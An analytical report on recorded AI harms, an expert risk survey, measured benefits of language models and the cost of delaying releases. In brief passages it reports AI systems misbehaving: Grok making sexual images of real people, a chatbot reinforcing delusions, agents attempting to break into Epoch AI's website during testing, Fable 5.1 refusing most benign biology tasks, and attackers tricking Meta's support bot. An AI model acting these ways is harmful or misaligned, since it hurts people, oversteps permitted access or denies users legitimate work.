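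Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that Atherton also attributes part of the long-term rise to greater press scrutiny. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds that some of its 14 themes are taking up a growing share of coverage, while others shrink or fluctuate. A harm could drop out of the news because it has become rarer or because it is no longer surprising.

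### Why a rising count need not mean more dangerous models

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose language models have 100 million users one year and 100 reported incidents, or one per million users. The next year they have 300 million users and 200 reported incidents, or about 0.67 per million. Reported incidents have doubled, but the rate per user has fallen by a third. The true rate would have fallen by two thirds if journalists had also become twice as likely to report each harm, and risen by a third if they had become half as likely.

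The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% in 2025. If the database recorded the same share of harms as before, harm per use rose only if use grew by less than 55%. This calculation requires separate figures for each technology, because the database includes driverless cars and facial recognition as well as language models.

The OECD points out that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share partly corrects for press interest in AI, but not for how much people use AI. More articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the share, even if AI became no safer.

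Total harm can also rise while the rate falls, as in the example, where the models became safer per user but the number of incidents doubled. The rate is the better guide to whether models are becoming more dangerous, but the total is more useful for estimating how much help victims need.

### What kinds of harm people report

Atherton groups the 148 entries from May to July 2026 as follows:

| Type of harm | Entries |
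|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political and civic manipulation | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and official records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, reputation and other misuse of identity | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public authorities and automated decisions | 8 |
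| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Each entry counts once, however large the incident. In one, scammers used an AI-generated image of a couple's missing puppy to ask them to pay a vet's bill. Another, added in the autumn, covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million.

Booth reports that entries about malicious use have grown the most since 2022, rising eightfold. Entries about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those about people's interactions with chatbots rose. These trends and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) both come from a tool that uses a language model to sort the entries. When Booth wrote, researchers had not fully validated the tool.

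### Self-harm, delusions and the lawsuits

At least eight of the eleven chatbot entries name ChatGPT or GPT-4o. One concerns the suicide of a web developer in Montreal, and another concerns a Californian who attempted suicide after GPT-4o allegedly reinforced his delusions. Several concern attacks by people who had reportedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand, including a school stabbing in Finland that injured three pupils.

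It is hard to tell from single cases how much the chatbot contributed. Suppose a product has 500 million users whose suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. About 45,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A transcript in which the model encourages suicide is much stronger evidence that it contributed than use alone. Estimating the total effect, however, would require comparing similar people who used the product differently.

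Families and states have taken several of these disputes to court. The parents who sued OpenAI over their son's death allege that it rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. According to the OECD monitor, parents from eight American states have sued Google, claiming that Gemini in school software erodes critical thinking and makes cheating easier. They want Gemini removed or placed under parents' control. New Mexico has sued Elon Musk, xAI and X, alleging that the companies ignored repeated warnings that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing sexual images of children.

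Only the first of these cases depends on how quickly a company launched. Google could have tested Gemini for another year and still faced the complaint about schools, and a company that ignores warnings wouldn't benefit from getting them sooner.

These are allegations, but such cases can lead to changes without a verdict. Iowa is distributing $126 million from a settlement with Meta over social media's effects on children, and the settlement also requires Meta to change its platforms. That case involved recommendation algorithms, not chatbots.

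### Sexual images and the Grok episode

In late December 2025, an update to Grok let users turn photographs of real women and minors into sexualised images. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour. At that rate it would have made about 160,000 in a day, and a database could record them all as a single entry.

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. By 19 January, xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. But on 30 January, Grok reportedly generated images after X users asked it to uncover redacted photographs of women and children in the Jeffrey Epstein files.

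Other sexual deepfakes come from unidentified tools. In September 2026, New York authorities shut down 12 websites that showed AI-generated pornography of about 1,200 people without their consent. Shutting down a website stops one route of distribution but does not remove copies of the images or of the software that made them.

### Fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks

Companies keep records of what people ask their hosted models to do, so they can see some misuse that journalists can't. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding tool, Claude Code. Google has alleged that a group called Outsider Enterprise used Gemini to build fake websites for text-message scams. Accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy.

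Such disclosures show that criminals and governments use these products, but not how often, because a company reports only the cases that its staff detect and decide to publish. A developer that searches harder for misuse will look worse than one that doesn't search. Developers of open-weight models can't produce comparable reports about copies running on other people's computers.

A cyberattack on the Canadian government affected 4,600 people and organisations, exposed 125,000 documents and led officials to shut down some public services temporarily. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, has responded to several attacks in which hackers used AI-driven software to work faster and on a larger scale. Attackers broke into government networks before they had language models, so a list of breaches can't show how much AI has added to the speed and number of attacks.

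### Why companies are hard to compare

ChatGPT may be prominent in the chatbot entries because it is more dangerous than its rivals or because more people use it. Suppose one product has eight serious incidents among 800 million users and another has two among 50 million. The second product's rate per user is four times as high, but with only two incidents, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half the first product's to 14 times as high.

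Researchers need more than the number of users to compare harms across models. For self-harm, they would need to know how many distressed people talk to each model and for how long. For sexual images, they would need to know how many requests each model receives to edit photographs of people. Companies rarely publish figures this detailed.

Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, reports name Meta but not the tool that made the scam. Any comparison based on incident reports therefore favours makers of little-known and open-weight models.

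The incident reports that California and the European Union require will fill only part of the gap, because the thresholds exclude most everyday harms.

### Which harms longer testing could have caught

The Grok episode is the clearest case of a fault that testers could have found before launch, by checking whether the model would undress a person in a photograph. xAI announced a block within weeks. More time would have helped only if xAI had treated the test result as a reason not to launch. Grok had already produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler in July 2025, soon after an update that relaxed its safety filters, so the company had recent experience of what weaker safeguards could do. There is no evidence that a rival's launch prompted either update.

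Testers could also plausibly have caught the fault in Meta's customer support bot that reportedly let attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts in May 2026. A bot that can restore access to accounts is an obvious target, and trying to trick it is a standard security test.

Harm from long conversations is harder to catch in testing. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, 10,000 random test conversations have about a 1% chance of including even one such case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 such cases daily. Testers can improve their odds by simulating vulnerable users. If one in a thousand of these simulated conversations goes badly wrong, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

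Testers can measure some of the behaviour involved with INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts that imitate people seeking companionship. Stanford HAI reports that the four model families tested encouraged attachment more often than they set boundaries. This kind of test can reveal a risky tendency before launch.

Longer testing would do little about false legal citations. Developers, judges and many lawyers already know that language models invent them, and the harm happens when someone files a document without checking it. Scams are different because the software often works as intended. A voice-cloning tool that does well in a test because it copies voices accurately can also help a scammer impersonate someone in a call to their mother. The Taiwanese romance scam began in 2022, so the recent pace of frontier releases can't have started it.

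Tests before launch can show how capable a model is of cyberattacks, but developers still have to decide who gets it and with which safeguards. Testing can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed. In late October 2026, agents built on publicly available frontier models tried to break into Epoch AI's website while a company called Trajectory Labs was testing them.

Haste is therefore a plausible cause of some recorded harms, mostly those that a simple test would have revealed. Many others depend less on a few extra weeks of testing than on how many people use the model, who has access to it, or whether the company is willing to act on warnings.

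### What 272 experts expected

Incident records cover only past harms, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about future ones. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons given, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 finished all three rounds.

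The survey covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that governments and companies would take practical, affordable steps. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

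| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The experts estimated that practical steps would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe by more than half, a larger proportional reduction than for the three risks that started with higher chances. But the survey didn't specify the steps, so one expert may have imagined better incident reporting and another an international treaty. One participant thought developers could reduce the competitive pressure fairly easily by forming a jointly owned insurance company and policing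 one another through it.

"Catastrophe" also covers very different outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, their lost wages would reach that figure, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

The categories overlap too. Competition between developers is dangerous mainly because it makes other harms more likely, including cyberattacks and unsafe chatbots. One participant attributed a teenager's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT partly to competition. The percentages for different risks therefore can't be added, and a high rating for competition doesn't measure how much harm it causes beyond what would have happened anyway.

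### How far the experts agreed, and who they were

When all the experts picked up to three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them, about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

The two results differ partly because different people answered. Only experts who claimed knowledge of a risk rated its severity, and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People may specialise in a risk because they already consider it serious.

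Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median, but they applied this test only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. Experts often agreed that the public was highly vulnerable and that governments and developers of general-purpose models bore the most responsibility. They agreed much less on ratings near the middle of the scale.

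On severity, the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. Their average estimate for competitive dynamics was 16.6%, with a 95% interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. That interval shows the uncertainty about the average, not the range of individual opinions. If half the experts had said 3% and the other half 30%, the average would be almost the same.

The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and two people were in Africa. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. Some participants volunteered, and 20% of the people invited by the researchers, directly or through other participants, completed the survey. Those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to take part. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track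 records do.

The last round ended in November 2025, before the Grok image episode, the release of Mythos and the Hugging Face breach. The ratings therefore can't show whether the events of 2026 would have made the experts more worried about the race.

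## Benefits measured after release and what competition adds

People also benefit from language models, and they lose some of those benefits when a release is delayed. Researchers have measured several kinds of benefit, but nearly all their studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. That comparison overstates what rapid releases add, because someone who waits three months for a new model still has the old one. It also can't show what competition adds, since a company with no rivals would have sold useful models too, though perhaps later and at a higher price.

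### The price of a fixed level of ability

Developers charge business customers by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than the average word. To separate falling prices from changes in quality, researchers pick a benchmark score and look for the lowest price of any model that reaches it. GPT-4, for example, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI recorded these prices for models that did at least as well:

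| Release date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. A trend line through all six prices gives Epoch AI's figure of 40-fold a year. On other benchmarks and at other target scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the fall between April 2023 and March 2025 at tenfold or more.

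Token prices can exaggerate how much customers save, because reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer. If a new model costs a fifth as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, the customer saves only 20%. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on competition mathematics. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

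Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, extends the record to 2026 and finds that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Prices fall 47% a year for the cheapest tier of models and 36% a year for the middle tier, halving every 1.10 and 1.55 years. These rates are much slower than Epoch AI's, presumably because the models in each tier keep improving.

### How much of the fall is due to competition

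Epoch AI's price records include a cut that looks like a response to rivals. In late July 2024, when GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which matched GPT-4o on a test of general knowledge and cost $3.50. Mistral released a $3.00 model the next day. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched a new version of GPT-4o at $4.38. A company can change a price within two weeks but can't build a frontier model that fast, so the timing is better evidence of a response to rivals here than it is for most launches. OpenAI may still have planned the cut earlier, or lowered the price because the new version was cheaper to run.

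An article from the same year, *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, also links falling prices to competition. One of its examples is DeepSeek, which cut the price of its V2 model by 46% after release. Such cuts are unusual. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model in their data whose price changed, so customers mostly get lower prices by moving to a newer model. This is an argument for frequent releases, including those that don't advance the frontier.

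Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of competition on prices by comparing all models with open-weight ones. Any hosting company can run open-weight models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. If prices for closed models fall faster, shrinking profit margins may explain the difference. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open-weight ones, so competition would explain little of the fall. On the mathematics test, they fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. The margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be zero on either test. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold annual fall to better algorithms and a smaller one to cheaper hardware.

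This method probably understates competition's contribution, because competition also pushes developers to find better algorithms. However, a monopolist's running costs would have fallen too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much work.

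A monopolist can keep more of a cost saving than competing developers can. Suppose the cost of serving a million tokens falls from $10 to $1, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $20. Intense competition would bring the price down with the cost, from $10 to $1, while a monopolist's most profitable price would fall only from $15 to $10.50. Real developers are somewhere between these extremes, and nobody outside the companies knows their costs well enough to say where.

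### What people would want for giving up chatbots

Most users pay nothing, so companies' revenue says little about what chatbots are worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve for the share who would accept an offer of p dollars:

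1/(1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

The median value is the offer that half the users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer from $0 to $500.

In a March 2026 survey of 1,908 respondents, the median value users placed on AI was about $11 a month and the mean was $124.50. The mean is much higher because a minority of users value AI very highly. About 12% refused even $500 to give up AI, and counting each of them at $500 adds roughly $60 to the mean. Multiplying the mean by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives a total benefit of $172 billion a year.

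Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four leading companies.

People answering a hypothetical question may not know what they would really accept, and the estimate doesn't subtract harms such as compulsive use or lost skills. It also omits most of what businesses gain. Its biggest limitation for a debate about release speed is that the question covers losing all AI tools at once, which is very different from having one fewer supplier or an older model.

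The surveys contain two hints about those smaller losses. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it more than people who used one. For the average user, the products seem to be close substitutes, so an extra supplier matters mainly because it keeps prices down.

The other hint is how value per user changed over time. It rose by 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, then fell slightly by July, although OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models in between. Better models may have helped existing users while newcomers, who value AI less, lowered the average. Still, the average user apparently gained little at first from that spring's launches.

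### Trials of AI at work

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or ban AI, and tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

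| Group | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later confidence intervals include zero, but the true time saving was probably larger than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Becker and colleagues think AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but they consider their data very weak evidence of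 the size of the increase.

Trials in other kinds of work mostly show gains, though not for everyone. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. The assistant improved performance at every level of education, with the largest gains among the less educated. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject. Language models raised average performance, but people who were bad at questioning and checking the models gained little or did worse.

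The benefit also depends on the task. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites one experiment in which developers finished a programming task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant, and another in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19% less likely to solve a problem that was beyond its abilities. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment with Alibaba's customer service staff in which AI improved the conversations but did not solve more of the customers' problems.

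All of these trials compare AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes much closer to testing whether newer models help. METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had only one task, in a field where developers work hardest to improve their models, so most jobs would gain less.

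Mathematicians also seem to have found the newer models useful. Epoch AI reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Part of that rise may come from authors becoming more open about using AI, but 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### From faster work to national productivity

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. More apps reached the app stores without a matching increase in downloads. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms and found one reason why output rose less than coding activity. When AI agents wrote more code, human reviewers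 took longer to check it and sent more of it back.

These bottlenecks may help explain why AI is hard to find in national statistics. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when the effect of rising share prices is included. Both effects come from extra spending and would largely disappear if the boom ended. The figures don't measure what people gain from using language models. Furman thinks AI has started to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

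冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reports that Furman suggested in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. The same article quotes another economist, Ilian Mihov, who sees no AI effect in the figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that most of the recent pickup in productivity began before language models spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pickup disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, however, Imas reads upward revisions to the data in early 2026 as a sign of gains from AI.

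The trials and the national figures are compatible. Furman said that perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, while most barely use it and some lose time learning it. If a tenth of firms became 5% more productive and the rest stayed the same, national productivity would rise by about 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

### Who uses cheap and open-weight models

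Three quarters of the chatbot users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed in March had no paid subscription. The most common uses were finding information (84%), getting practical guidance (55%) and writing (54%). Competition for users gives companies a reason to offer free versions, although a company without rivals might also offer one to attract customers.

Few Americans knowingly use open-weight models. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used these models. The share of businesses paying for platforms associated with them was also below 6%. Some people may unknowingly use an open-weight model inside another company's product, and neither figure would include them.

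The pattern is very different among software companies that shop around. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) examined OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. Between November 2025 and May 2026, about 84% of the tokens in the sample went to models that scored more than 10% below the best available. In one week of August, six models handled 80% of the traffic. They averaged 77% of the top model's benchmark score and cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5.

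Tunguz, an investor in software startups, finds that companies favour cheap models for high-volume applications and pay for the best ones when designing software or its security. OpenRouter attracts price-conscious customers, and its data leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the 84% can't be a market share. It does show that many programmers who could easily choose the best model decide they don't need it.

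Cheap models depend partly on expensive ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. If developers of cheap models learn from frontier releases or hurry to match them, slower progress at the frontier would eventually slow the improvement of cheap models too.

### What a three-month delay would cost

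The survey estimates allow a rough calculation. If the annual benefit is B, a delay lasts d months, and a share g of the benefit depends on having the new model, then

cost of delay = B × g × d/12

Take B as $183 billion and d as three months. The cost depends mostly on what people can use in the meantime:

| What users have during the delay | Share lost (g) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tools at all | 100% | $46 billion |
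| The previous model | 10% | $4.6 billion |
| The previous model, but half of them switch to an equally good rival | 5% | $2.3 billion |

The first row doesn't apply to a delayed launch, because users would keep their existing chatbots. The 10% in the second row is an assumption, probably a generous one for consumers. If better models caused all of the 27% rise in value per user between July 2025 and March 2026, three months of progress would be worth about 9%. Value per user was flat in the months that followed, which suggests the gain from three months of progress is smaller than that.

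The last row shows that one company's delay costs the public less when there is competition, because people can switch to another developer's model. They could not do that under a rule that kept every developer three months behind. Such a rule would cost about $18 billion a year for as long as models kept improving at the 10% rate.

These sums leave out most gains to businesses. If AI has raised American output by half a percent, the gain is roughly $170 billion a year. Adding it to the survey estimate would about double the cost of a delay, to $9 billion in the second row. This counts some benefits twice, because almost half of the surveyed users use AI at work. The calculation also excludes other countries and scientific discoveries. Some benefits don't require a public launch. For example, Anthropic's partners used a restricted model to repair software flaws.

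Some users would lose much more than others by not having the newer model. The median survey user values all AI tools at about $11 a month, so a tenth of that for three months is less than $4. An engineer who spends four hours a week on work like METR's task would save about 23 hours over those three months with the newer model.

A delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs. A delay that costs $4.6 billion would have to lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 4.6 percentage points, or prevent $4.6 billion of everyday harm. If testers don't use the delay to find or fix problems, it prevents almost no harm but still costs the same.

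### When another release isn't worth the trouble

Users can't absorb every launch. Tunguz counts about two new models from major developers every three days, but a large improvement in the best score only about every three and a half months. A customer who upgraded only for those improvements would switch three or four times a year and miss little. Furman argues in the interview with 冯 that people use only a small fraction of what existing models can do. If so, training staff and reorganising work could bring larger near-term gains than the next model.

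A higher score also does not guarantee that a model is ready for a job. Hong tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

An upgrade can make a product worse for some customers. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that Fable 5.1 reasoned noticeably better when it answered, but that it refused a large share of biology questions. On one benchmark it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. A laboratory that switched automatically would have lost a working tool, so customers need to test each new version before relying on it.

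Suppose a business spends $10,000 a month on a model, and a new one does the same work for 20% less. Testing the replacement takes an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000. The business saves $2,000 a month, so it recovers that cost in two months. But if it switches again after seven weeks, the median time that a model has led Epoch AI's index, it will have saved only about $3,200, less than it spent on testing.

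A business can avoid this by skipping releases, as long as the developer keeps the old model running. Retirements as quick as GPT-5.5's force some customers to switch even if the replacement doesn't suit them. Developers could spare customers much of this by supporting each version for longer, without slowing new releases.
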